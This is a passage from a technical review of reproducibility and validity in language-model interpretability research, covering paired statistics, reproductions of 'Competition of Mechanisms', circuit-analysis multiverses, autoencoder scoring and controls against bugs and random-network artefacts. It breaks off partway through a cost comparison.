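Suppose a tester rewords 500 IOI prompts, the mean logit difference falls by 0.15, and the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If the tester compares each reworded prompt with its original, the standard error is 0.029 and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.21 to −0.09. With a separate sample of 500 prompts for each condition, the standard error would be 0.092 and the interval would run from −0.33 to 0.03, which includes zero. The tester would need 5,000 prompts per condition to match the precision of the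 paired design.

To keep the comparison paired, each reworded prompt should come from one original prompt and keep its names. If the tester drops a reworded prompt because the model fails on it, the tester should also drop the original and report how many pairs were lost. The model tends to respond similarly to prompts from the same template, so a confidence interval that treats them as independent may be too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole templates. The tester draws 15 templates with replacement from the 15 IOI templates, recomputes the effect, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For a ratio such as faithfulness, the tester recomputes the whole ratio each time.

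When each example is simply right or wrong, only the examples that change matter. If g examples go from wrong to right and l go from right to wrong, the difference in accuracy is (g − l)/n, with standard error

√(g + l − (g − l)²/n) / n

### Reproducing *Competition of Mechanisms*

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model does when a prompt contradicts a fact it has learned. A typical prompt is "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can recall "Apple" or copy "Google". On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the copied word 96% of the time.

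To see where this preference arises, Ortu and colleagues converted each component's output into logits for the two words and subtracted one from the other. They concluded that the early layers encode the fact at the subject's position ("iPhone") and the false answer at its own position. Attention contributes more to the outcome than the MLP layers, which process each position separately. A few heads in the later layers are especially influential, and those that favour the fact do so by lowering the logit of the copied word.

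"Competition of Mechanisms" multiplied the attention from the final token to the false word by a factor α in two heads, L10H7 and L11H10 (head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11). With α = 5, the share of factual answers rose from 4% to 50%.

Three teams published reproductions in 2025. They share a co-author, Maria Heuss of the University of Amsterdam, so they are not fully independent. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, found the released code scattered over several branches of the repository, and many scripts needed substantial changes before they worked. They merged the branches, fixed errors that altered the results, and rewrote the plotting scripts. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, also reran the code. They note that the original team had shared its prompts but not the results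 of its runs, so there were no stored outputs to compare with the new ones.

Ortu and colleagues write that they kept only prompts for which the model completes the fact correctly when the contradiction is absent. Dotsinski and colleagues found that this was true of 9,137 of the 10,000 Pythia-6.9B prompts but only 5,179 of the 10,000 GPT-2 small prompts. They pooled the two sets and filtered them again for each model, which left 6,098 prompts for GPT-2 small and 10,697 for Pythia-6.9B.

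| GPT-2 small | Prompts | Factual answers, unmodified | Factual answers, α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues | 10,000 | 4% | 50% |
| Campregher and colleagues | The same 10,000 | 4.1% | 50.3% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | 6,098 after refiltering | 5.0% | 46% |

Campregher and colleagues matched both published figures to the last printed digit. Dotsinski's team changed the data before computing its percentages, so its 46% is more a first robustness result than a failed match. The published numbers are reproducible, but they apply to a different set of prompts from the one in the paper.

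Campregher's team found one small mismatch. The original paper reports 5 as the best value of α for GPT-2 small, but in the rerun α = 10 gave 5,274 factual answers and α = 5 gave 5,032. The team does not report how many prompts changed in each direction. Even if as many prompts as possible changed, the formula above gives a 95% interval of about 0.5 to 4.3 percentage points for the gain, so the difference is probably real, though too small to matter much.

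The other GPT-2 findings also matched. Dotsinski and colleagues saw almost no competition in layers 0 to 4. In later layers, attention favoured the copied word by up to about 1.3 logits in a single layer, and the MLP layers favoured it by up to about 0.7. Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, also confirmed that the competition in GPT-2 arises mainly in later layers and depends on a subset of attention heads. In Pythia-6.9B, Dotsinski's team again found that attention dominates and that some heads specialise. But neither their results nor the original paper's showed the fact at the subject's position in that model. The positions that mattered most were those of the relation, in words like "was developed by".

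### Changing the model, the prompts and the topic

After reproducing most of the baseline, Dotsinski and colleagues repeated the analysis on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its first 15 layers had practically no effect on either the factual or the copied word, and its last layer alone supplied about half of the final logits. They found only one head that strongly favoured the copied word. Switching it off, or boosting the two heads that most favoured the fact, raised factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Either more heads are involved in Llama, or the method of converting outputs to logits fails to find the right ones.

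They also turned the second sentence into a question, as in "What company developed iPhone? Answer:". GPT-2 small then gave the fact on 49.8% of prompts without any intervention, compared with 5.0% before. Much of an increase this large probably comes from the wording, since the model can no longer just repeat the first sentence. But the examples changed too, because the 4,329 question prompts went through extra filtering and include some that were not in the first set.

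Boosting the two heads on these questions raised factual answers from 49.8% to 63.5% of all 4,329 prompts. The factual share after the boost appears to be 94% if we count only prompts on which the model gave either the factual or the copied word, but this excludes about 1,400 prompts on which the boost made it give neither. Most of the apparent gain came from these prompts, where the model stopped giving the copied word but didn't give the factual one.

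The topic of the prompts also mattered. Over half of the GPT-2 prompts are about vehicles or computers, and many of these name the answer in the subject ("Honda Aviator", "Microsoft Office 2007"). After the boost, the fact won only in those two categories and telecoms. Campregher and colleagues measured the effect of having the answer in the subject by splitting the prompts. With α = 10, GPT-2 small gave the fact on 71% of the 6,229 prompts whose subject contains the answer and on 23% of the other 3,771. So a good part of the original 50% probably comes from copying the answer out of the subject.

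In another test, Campregher's team replaced the false statement with the true one, so that the prompt already contained "Apple". Boosting the heads lowered GPT-2's share of factual answers to below 90% with α = 5 and below 70% with α = 10, which suggests that the heads suppress copying in general rather than only falsehoods. This fits earlier work by Wang and colleagues, who found that the same two heads in the IOI circuit lower the score of the correct name. As a control, the team boosted randomly chosen heads in the same layers, and the model mostly went on copying with α up to 10.

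| Original claim | Original models | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| The competition takes place in later layers | Matched in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B | Also true of Llama 3.1 8B |
| A few heads decide the outcome | Matched in both | Only one strong head found in Llama; the heads vary somewhat with the topic |
| The subject's position encodes the fact | Matched in GPT-2 small only | Seems to depend on subjects that contain the answer |
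| Boosting selected heads favours the fact | Matched in GPT-2 small | Weaker without the answer in the subject; harmful when the prompt is true |

Both reproduction teams confirmed the main GPT-2 results but disagree about what the heads do. Wiegman and colleagues describe the heads as regulators that penalise copying a false word and reward copying a true one, whereas Campregher's team found that they suppress true words too. Matching the baseline therefore did not settle how to interpret the results.

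### When two changes interact

Testing one factor at a time can miss the effect of changing two together. Campregher's team supplies a clear example. In some runs it rewrote the first sentence to begin "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" and left the second unchanged. All four cells in this table use the same 10,000 facts:

| First sentence | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 50.3% | 52.7% |
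| "Consider ..." | 76.5% | 54.3% |

Starting from the top left, raising α alone adds 2.4 points and rewriting the sentence alone adds 26.2. Making both changes gives 54.3%, almost 25 points below the 78.9% expected if the two effects added up. A tester who tried each change separately would conclude that both help, but would not see that they work badly together. Campregher and colleagues suggest that matching sentences strengthen the model's tendency to copy, so a larger α is needed to counter it.

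The size of an interaction, and even its direction, can depend on the scale used to measure it. Dotsinski and colleagues replaced "Redefine" with other opening words and boosted the same two heads. The boost raised the factual share by 41 points with "Redefine" (from 5.0% to 46%) and by 29 points with "Review" (from 1.9% to 31%). The ratio of factual to copied answers rose 16-fold with "Redefine" and 23-fold with "Review". The boost therefore looks weaker with "Review" when measured by share, but stronger when measured by ratio. Testers should choose the scale in advance, preferably the one used in the original claim.

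A multiverse analysis covers interactions because it includes every combination of choices, but the number of runs grows quickly. With seven factors and four options each, changing one factor at a time takes 22 runs, including the baseline, while the full multiverse takes 4⁷ = 16,384. If the multiverse includes the original paper's combination, that run should return the reference value and so serves as a baseline check.

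### Ablations and metrics

The choice of ablation and metric can change which components look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Fred Zhang and Neel Nanda compared ways of corrupting a prompt and ways of scoring the effect of patching. They found that adding random noise to the model's representation of a word could lead to different conclusions from replacing the word with a similar one. They preferred replacement because noise can push the model into states that ordinary text never produces.

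They also preferred the logit difference to the probability of the right answer, which can obscure components that work against that answer. If corruption has already reduced the probability to 0.01, a component that halves it lowers it by only 0.005 but could lower the logit difference by 0.7.

A year later, Miller and colleagues concluded that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit, because the type of ablation determines what the circuit has to do. For instance, the circuit only has to identify the name under mean ablation, but it may have to do more under zero ablation.

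In the more recent *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Alireza Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the same set of connections under two rules. One kept only the selected connections, and the other kept every output of any component with at least one selected connection. The looser rule raised accuracy by 0.22 in their smallest model and by 0.85 in their largest.

### A multiverse of circuit analyses

Mahale had a legal reason for comparing analysts' conclusions about IOI in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work, and a circuit could in principle be part of that documentation.

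The study varies seven choices, and each option comes from a published implementation:

| Choice | Options | Flip rate with this choice fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 6 | 70.2% |
| Size threshold | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt wording | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

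Two of the seven ablation methods don't use corrupted prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and corruption. Multiplying by the other options gives 22 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications. The abstract calls all 15,840 pre-registered, but the registered plan had 18,480. The number fell because one discovery objective failed to run.

Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour arises (early, middle or late layers) and how large the circuit is (sparse, moderate or distributed). No circuit met the threshold for 8,279 specifications (52.3%), and the other 7,561 each produced a statement.

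The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different statements. If n_c specifications give statement c, and N is the total number, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Suppose five specifications yield three "early" statements and two "late" ones. Then F = 1 − (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Counting pairs gives the same answer, since 6 of the 10 pairs disagree.

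To see how much one choice matters, Mahale compares only pairs that use the same option for that choice. In the example, if one metric produced all three "early" statements and another produced both "late" ones, none of these pairs would disagree and the flip rate would fall to 0. But if the first metric produced two "early" and one "late", and the second produced one of each, three of the four remaining pairs would disagree and the flip rate would rise to 0.75. Fixing a choice therefore does not guarantee more agreement.

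Across the 7,561 statements, the flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, a distributed circuit in early layers, made up 41.1%, and the second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers, made up 28.5%. The two statements contradict each other, though they describe the same model on the same task. Mahale had proposed that, even under the loosest standard considered, a statement should be fit for regulatory filing only if at least 80% of specifications produced it.

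Of the seven choices, fixing the metric lowered the flip rate most, but only to 59.4%. Circuit size mattered more. When Mahale compared only circuits with the same number of connections, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, or 27.1% if the statement also left out size. Size is a result of the analysis, not one of the seven choices, so the 27% estimates how often analysts would still disagree after ending up with circuits of equal size, while the 73.2% estimates how often analysts with different settings would file different statements.

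Even the 27% is hard to interpret, because it averages over very different circuits. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always produced the same statement, so comparing them never produced a flip. Recalculated from Mahale's counts without those circuits, the flip rate is about 45%, and most of the pairs behind that figure compare circuits with only ten of the model's 32,491 connections. The discovered circuits do carry some information, since random circuits matched for size had a flip rate of 42.3% over the full range, compared with 27% for the discovered ones.

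The multiverse also shows why testing one factor alone can mislead. Mahale attributed 78.8% of the variation in circuit size to the interaction between the ablation method and the type of corrupted prompt, and only 4.4% to the ablation method by itself.

Readers have good reasons to be cautious about the 73.2%. The study has one author and covers one model and one task. Mahale has registered a repeat on Pythia-160m but has not yet run it. The threshold also removed 77.9% of the specifications that used the sufficiency metric but only 0.3% of those that used comprehensiveness, which measures the damage from removing the circuit. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the surviving statements instead of the planned 25%.

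The flip rate also gives every specification equal weight, but analysts probably cluster around a few familiar settings. Nobody might choose some of the combinations, even though each option appears in published work. Mahale's confidence interval for the 73.2% (72.5% to 73.8%) applies only to the chosen grid, so it doesn't cover this uncertainty. The study tests automated ways of finding circuits, so it isn't direct evidence about the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported for a circuit they built by hand.

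### Different circuits for the same computation

The median pair of circuits in Mahale's study shared only 4% of their connections (the number in both circuits divided by the number in either). This low overlap may not matter if the model has several redundant routes to an answer, since two circuits might then share few connections and still do the same thing.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found evidence for this in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to continue a repeated sequence of words. The researchers drew the words from four bands of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control, and extracted 75 circuits using three samples per condition. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1, which could suggest that the models process rare and common words differently.

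To test whether connections found in only one of the five conditions were specialised, the team added them to the connections shared by all five. Specialised connections should help most with the words they came from, but in the largest model the added connections raised accuracy by 0.756 on those words and by 0.733 on the others. The second gain was 97% of the first, and across the five models this ratio ranged from 81% to 97%. Circuits from three independent extractions in the same band were also interchangeable. In the largest model, only 21–27% of connections recurred in all three, yet each circuit did about as well on the other samples' test data as on its own.

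Finding no specialisation could also mean that the method can't detect it, so the team trained small transformers on an artificial task with two rules that use different components. The same procedure detected a difference there.

The figures above use activations from corrupted prompts. The result is less secure under mean ablation, where the ratio for the largest model drops to 66%. According to the paper, the advantage for a circuit's own band is not statistically significant under mean ablation in any model. But as with a baseline run, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two quantities are equal.

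Mahale answers the redundancy argument by checking whether circuits succeed and fail on the same examples. Two circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples. To judge whether this is high, Mahale uses Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement A with the agreement E expected by chance:

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Here it was 0.015, and chance alone would give about 59.7% agreement. Circuits that carried out the same computation should make many of the same mistakes, but these circuits did not.

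This objection is reasonable, but a third of Mahale's circuits have only ten connections, and the smallest circuits were right about 51% of the time. If being right means ranking the correct name above the wrong one, that is close to chance, and two circuits performing at chance will have a kappa near zero whatever is happening inside the model. The larger circuits are better evidence. Accuracy rose to 95% with size, but kappa never exceeded 0.047.

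The same correction weakens one piece of evidence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples. But the circuits were right on roughly 88–96% of examples, and independent errors at those rates would produce agreement of about 79–92%. The transfer tests are therefore the main evidence that the circuits are interchangeable.

The two studies may both be right, since one varied the words in the prompt and the other varied the method of analysis. Their circuits also differ in accuracy. In the four larger Pythia models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy, while Mahale's pool includes circuits that barely perform the task. A more direct test would take circuits from many specifications, keep those above a minimum accuracy fixed in advance, and measure transfer and kappa.

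### Scores for explanations of features

Results other than circuits also depend on such choices. Researchers often judge a sparse autoencoder by asking one language model to describe each feature in words and another to predict from the description where the feature is active. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the resulting scores reflect the features or the way the scores are produced. It used autoencoders for two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

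They varied four parts of the procedure: the text corpus, the random draw of examples, the model that writes the description, and the wording of the description. They measured consistency by the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score under one condition gives almost no information about its score under another. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

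| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Describing model | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The columns show four common scores. In simulation, the scoring model predicts how active the feature is on each token. In detection, it identifies which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it predicts whether marked tokens activate it. Purity measures whether the feature's strongest activations all fit the described concept.

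The random draw had some of the largest effects of the four choices, though it should matter least. For simulation, it accounted for 59% of the variation in scores, while the type of autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. Averages hide much of this. Across the four corpora, for example, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 while the scores of individual features changed. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as expected by chance, or less. This matters when selecting particular features to study or to steer a model with.

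In some cases, consistency between corpora may be low because a feature, such as one for computer code, really is harder to describe from Wikipedia text. That doesn't explain the poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are both collections of general text. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the procedure affects scores more than the type of autoencoder does, but the size of the difference depends on which corpora and autoencoders they compared. A study with more similar corpora or more varied autoencoders would find a smaller difference. Their estimates are also approximate because they used a single scoring model and one layer of each network, and did not run every combination of choices.

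They recommend repeating the evaluation with several random draws before comparing autoencoders, and treating an intraclass correlation below 0.5 as unreliable. Averaging over draws also makes the scores more consistent. If one draw has an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k draws has a correlation of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For detection on Pythia-160M, where r is 0.18, five draws raise reliability above 0.5, and about 14 would raise it to 0.75, the usual standard for good reliability. For simulation, r is indistinguishable from zero. Even if r were 0.036, the top of its confidence interval, a tester would need 27 draws to pass 0.5.

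## Results that reproduce exactly and are still wrong

A baseline run that matches the reference value shows that the released code produces the published number (reproducibility), but not that the number supports the claim (validity). A result can have either property without the other.

A reproducible result can be invalid for at least three reasons. The original code may contain a bug, which the tester reproduces along with the result. The measurement might give much the same score if the claim were false. Or the number may be correct, but the paper may misinterpret it.

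Researchers use controls to look for these problems. A negative control contains nothing for the method to find, so it should score low, while a positive control contains something known, so it should score high. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses autoencoders with random weights or shuffled feature directions as negative controls, and a perfect autoencoder built from the known features of artificial data as a positive control. A matched control resembles the thing being tested in everything except the property the claim is about.

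### Bugs that a reproduction repeats

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, describes a bug in an existing program for ablating attention heads. In GPT-2 small, each of a layer's 12 heads produces 64 numbers at each position. The layer puts them side by side and multiplies the resulting list of 768 by an output matrix. If z₁ is the first head's 64 numbers and W₁ the rows of the matrix that multiply them, the layer's output (leaving out a constant bias) is

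z₁W₁ + z₂W₂ + ... + z₁₂W₁₂

To ablate the third head, the program should have set z₃ to zero, but it zeroed the third block of 64 numbers in the output instead. All 12 heads contribute to those numbers, so the program removed part of every head's contribution and left most of the third head's in place.

Huang compared the faulty and correct versions on a copying task, in which the model reads four words, then the first three again, and has to supply the fourth. The two versions' effects had a correlation of 0.057 across the model's 144 heads, and their lists of the five most important heads had none in common. When Huang reran the whole comparison, the result files were identical except for the timestamp, so the wrong effects reproduced as exactly as the right ones.

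A reproduction gate can even hinder a careful tester here. Running the faulty program reproduces its ranking of heads, but a tester who writes the ablation correctly will get a different ranking and may waste days looking for a mistake in the correct code. Huang's code includes a test that would have exposed the bug. It ablates one head in a tiny model and checks that only that head's output changes before the layer mixes the heads' outputs together. A tester who finds such a bug should still match the published number with the faulty code before fixing it.

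*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports a bug in per-head attribution, which estimates how much each head adds to a chosen direction in the model's activations. In this case, the direction was associated with refusing a request in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. The contributions of the heads, the MLP layers and the initial embedding should add up to what the model actually writes along that direction, but their sum was 3.05 times the true total.

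OLMo-3 normalizes the output of each attention or MLP block before adding it to the model's running total. The attribution code skipped this step, which doesn't arise in Llama or Qwen models because they normalize a block's input instead. The operation, RMSNorm, divides a list x by its root-mean-square size and multiplies it by learned weights γ:

RMSNorm(x) = (γ / √(mean(x²) + ε)) ⊙ x

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a given token and layer, the part in brackets is a fixed list of multipliers. The code can therefore apply it to each head's contribution separately, and the parts will still add up to the whole. This correction brought the ratio to 0.9999. It also raised the MLP layers' share from 0.23 to 0.384, so simply dividing everything by 3.05 would not have repaired the result.

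The project already had a check on this ratio, but it required only a value of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a value between 0.90 and 1.10.

Bal (2026) used a positive control to find a third bug, in an audit of sparse autoencoders titled *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*. The audit tested features by steering, which means forcing a feature on and measuring how the output changes. The first version of the test always pushed in the positive direction, although some features match a direction with the opposite sign. The control was a small model where the effect was known to be positive, but the test measured exactly zero. Without the control, the zero would have looked like a finding, because every rerun would have reproduced it.

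### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures, because it ran many statistical tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar findings from neural networks with random weights:

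| Method | Finding in random networks |
|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that influence the output | The maps can still look plausible |
| Probes | They can recover information with high accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Some of their features appear interpretable |
| Circuit discovery | Exhaustive searches of toy networks find many incompatible circuits |
| Causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm | It can find a match in a network that never learned the algorithm |

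A probe can succeed on a random network because the network scrambles its input without erasing it. The probe may still detect which words were in the sentence, and those words alone are often enough to predict the answer.

The paper proposes a test that compares the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The tester applies the same method to B copies of the network with randomized weights and counts the number k that score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is

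p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If 2 of 100 random networks score as well, p is 3/101, or about 0.03. The smallest possible value is 0.0099 with 100 random networks and 0.048 with 20.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, an older language model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations. The random networks for this task kept the trained word embeddings, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variation in location. The share explained fell to about 38% by the last layer of the random networks but rose slightly in the trained one, and the difference was clear by the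 final layers.

The test rejects some claims and supports others. Because the sentiment probe failed it, the probe's accuracy can't support a claim that BERT learned to compute sentiment. BERT's layers may still contain information about sentiment, and training may have added some of it. What the test measures also depends on which weights are randomized. Randomizing all of them tests whether training contributed at all, while randomizing all but the embeddings tests whether training the later layers did.

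The paper calls this test a low bar, because an explanation can beat every random network and still not be the only one that fits. Its example is a network that copies an input X, either 0 or 1, to two components A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If either component is ablated to 0, the other still gives the right output, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have perfect faithfulness. Someone could publish {A} as the only mechanism, and every reproduction would return the same perfect score.

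A different intervention distinguishes these circuits. If the input is 0, forcing A to 1 makes the full network output 1, but the circuit containing only B still outputs 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way. In a real network, researchers often don't know which intervention would separate the candidates. The backup heads in the IOI circuit are an example of such redundancy in practice.

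### Autoencoders with random parts

Random controls have also cast doubt on common scores for sparse autoencoders. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders in which some components stayed at or near their random starting values. If the scores reflected how well an autoencoder had learned the model's features, these versions should have done much worse:

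| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

One of the three partly random versions allowed training to turn each feature direction by up to 37 degrees, so it had some room to learn. But the team found the same weakness in artificial data with 3,200 known features. In the more realistic of two settings, four types of autoencoder each reconstructed about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%.

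Trained autoencoders can still do better than random ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes a test on the IOI circuit in which researchers try to control the model's choice of name by editing a few features. An autoencoder with random feature directions does markedly worse on this test than a trained one. The review also notes that causal-editing scores for both kinds cluster near 0.5 at two other layers that Korznikov's team tried, so those layers are of little use for comparing them.

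### Scores with no room to move

A score can also miss an effect because it is already at its minimum or maximum. GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 addition problems correctly, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. A report of "no effect on arithmetic" would reproduce exactly but would provide no evidence about the ablated head. On the copying task, the model was right 99.5% of the time, and an ablation could make it much less confident without changing its top answer. Huang therefore used the log-probability of the correct answer, which can still fall in both cases.

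Huang used this measure to pick the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which multiplies its probability by about 0.66. The matched controls were 1,000 random sets of five heads, with an average effect of 0.029, and 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the chosen five, with an average effect of 0.051. None of the 2,000 sets had as large an effect as the chosen heads.

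But the same five heads also lowered the log-probability on arithmetic by 0.273, about two-thirds as much as on copying. The difference between the tasks was not clearly larger than for random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker still in a planned rerun with 500 examples (p = 0.274). The heads matter for copying in GPT-2, but the experiment doesn't show that they are specific to it. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative, the chosen heads passed this test.

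Reblitz-Richardson met the same problem when testing whether a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, can change its mind about refusing. Inserting text that made a harmless request look harmful led the model to refuse in 7 of 7 cases, while inserting text that excused a harmful request led it to comply in 0 of 7. The model therefore seemed able to switch to refusing but not to complying. However, it was already refusing the harmful requests as firmly as the measure could record, and with only seven cases, the true rate of compliance could have been as high as about 43%. Stronger excuses changed the answer in 6 of 10 cases.

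Claims that something is absent need a positive control for the same reason. Another of the program's tests checked whether a direction in OLMo's activations lay within a subspace associated with moral content. At the position where the model decides whether to refuse, known moral directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, while the top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557. A low score at that position is therefore not evidence that a direction is unrelated to morality.

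### Correct numbers that mean something else

An earlier paper from the same program, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), contains a result that its author later had to correct. It trains probes to separate morally loaded sentences from neutral ones at 37 stages of the training of OLMo-2 1B. Accuracy soon levels off at about 95%, so the paper also measures how much random noise it takes to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. After 10,000 training steps, this noise level averaged 44.0 in late layers and 3.0 in early layers, a ratio of 14.7. After 36,000 steps, the ratio was 7.1. The first version of the paper took such ratios to mean that late layers represent the distinction more robustly.

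Typical activations are about 0.13 in the early layers and 1.0 in the late ones, so noise of size 1 is about as large as a late-layer activation but nearly eight times as large as an early-layer one. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer to the same typical size and retrained the probes, the ratio stayed near 2 throughout training, and at 8 of the 37 stages tolerance no longer increased from early to middle to late layers. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that even the remaining factor of 2 is a real difference, because layers can also differ in the shape of their activations.

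The original ratios were calculated correctly, and anyone who ran the code would have got them. They measure how much absolute noise each layer tolerates, but the paper used them to compare the quality of the layers' representations. The calibration paper recounts this mistake but gets the original claim backwards, describing late layers as the more fragile ones.

One comparison within a single layer also shrank, although such comparisons had seemed safe. Reblitz-Richardson had compared three fine-tuned copies of the model and found that the one trained on repetitive moral statements tolerated the least noise. That copy's activations were about 10% smaller than the others'. Rescaling removed about two-thirds of the difference in noise tolerance, and the 95% interval for the remaining difference only just excludes zero (0.01 to 0.91).

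The research program's written checks missed the original error, which was found only after publication, in a fresh reading of the project's ledger of claims. All of this evidence, including the attribution bug, comes from one program with a single author. The calibration paper covers four models but shows each of its six failures on only one or two of them, and the threefold overshoot only on OLMo. It also describes only errors that the program caught, so it can't show how many errors such checks miss.

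The number of features an autoencoder recovers is also easy to misread. Researchers often count a feature as recovered if some direction in the autoencoder has an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it. Bal's audit tested whether those directions also had a causal effect, using a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of them well. In a deliberately degraded autoencoder, 17 of the 22 best-matching directions (77%) never became active when their feature was present, so ablating them did nothing. In a good autoencoder, this happened for 2 of 22 (9%).

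The paper's abstract presents the 77% as a share of the features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but it is a share of all 22 best matches, including poor ones. The degraded autoencoder recovered only about 11% of the features at that threshold, or two or three of the 22, and Bal identifies just one of the 17 inactive matches as having passed. When Bal retrained both autoencoders with all randomness fixed, 3 of the 18 features recovered by the degraded one were inactive (17%), compared with 2 of 22 (9%) for the good one, a difference of one feature.

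The two failures in the good autoencoder are better evidence against the cosine measure, because both matches had a similarity above 0.999. The toy model stored pairs of features as opposite directions, for example W₁ ≈ −W₈. The autoencoder learned one direction for each pair, and since its activations can't be negative, that direction was active for feature 1 but never for feature 8. But forcing it on with a negative sign changed feature 8's output 310 times as much as it changed the other features' outputs on average. The claim of "no causal effect" therefore holds for ablation but not for steering.

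Bal also tried the audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2 small. Only 7 of 83 concepts passed, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of those seven matches was never active, so the rate in real models remains very uncertain.

### Controls before and after the gate

Some of these controls need a matched baseline and others don't:

| Problem | Control that exposes it | When to run it |
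|---|---|---|
| Ablation that affects every head | Check that only one head's activation changes | Before the gate |
| Attribution that skips normalization | Check that the parts add up to the whole, with an upper and a lower limit | Before |
| Steering in the wrong direction | A small model with a known answer | Before |
| Accuracy at its minimum or maximum | The unablated model's score | Before |
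| Matched features that are never active | Count how often each is active when its concept is present | Before, if the authors released the autoencoder |
| Probe that works on random networks | The same probe on randomized copies | After |
| Several circuits with perfect faithfulness | Force single components to new values | After |
| Autoencoder score that random parts can earn | Autoencoders with frozen random components | After |
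| Effect that isn't specific to the chosen heads or task | Random heads from the same layers, and a second task | After |
| Noise tolerance that follows activation size | Rescale every layer | After |

The controls marked "before" test the tools or the released files and don't depend on reproducing the published score. Most of the others compare the published score with a second one, so the tester first needs a setup that reproduces the published score.

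When reproduction takes a lot of compute, it may make sense to run even these controls first. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on an A100 GPU for each autoencoder, so reproducing a comparison of 20 would take about 240 hours. By contrast, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes several controls that take no more compute than one run of the model, such as shuffling the labels or randomly rotating the activations. If one of these shows that the score can't support the claim, reproducing the score exactly is a poor use of compute.

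Suppose the reproduction costs C and fails with probability f, the control costs c and fails with probability q, the two outcomes are independent, and the tester stops at the first failure. The expected costs are

Control first: c + (1 − q)C

Reproduction first: C + (1 − f)c

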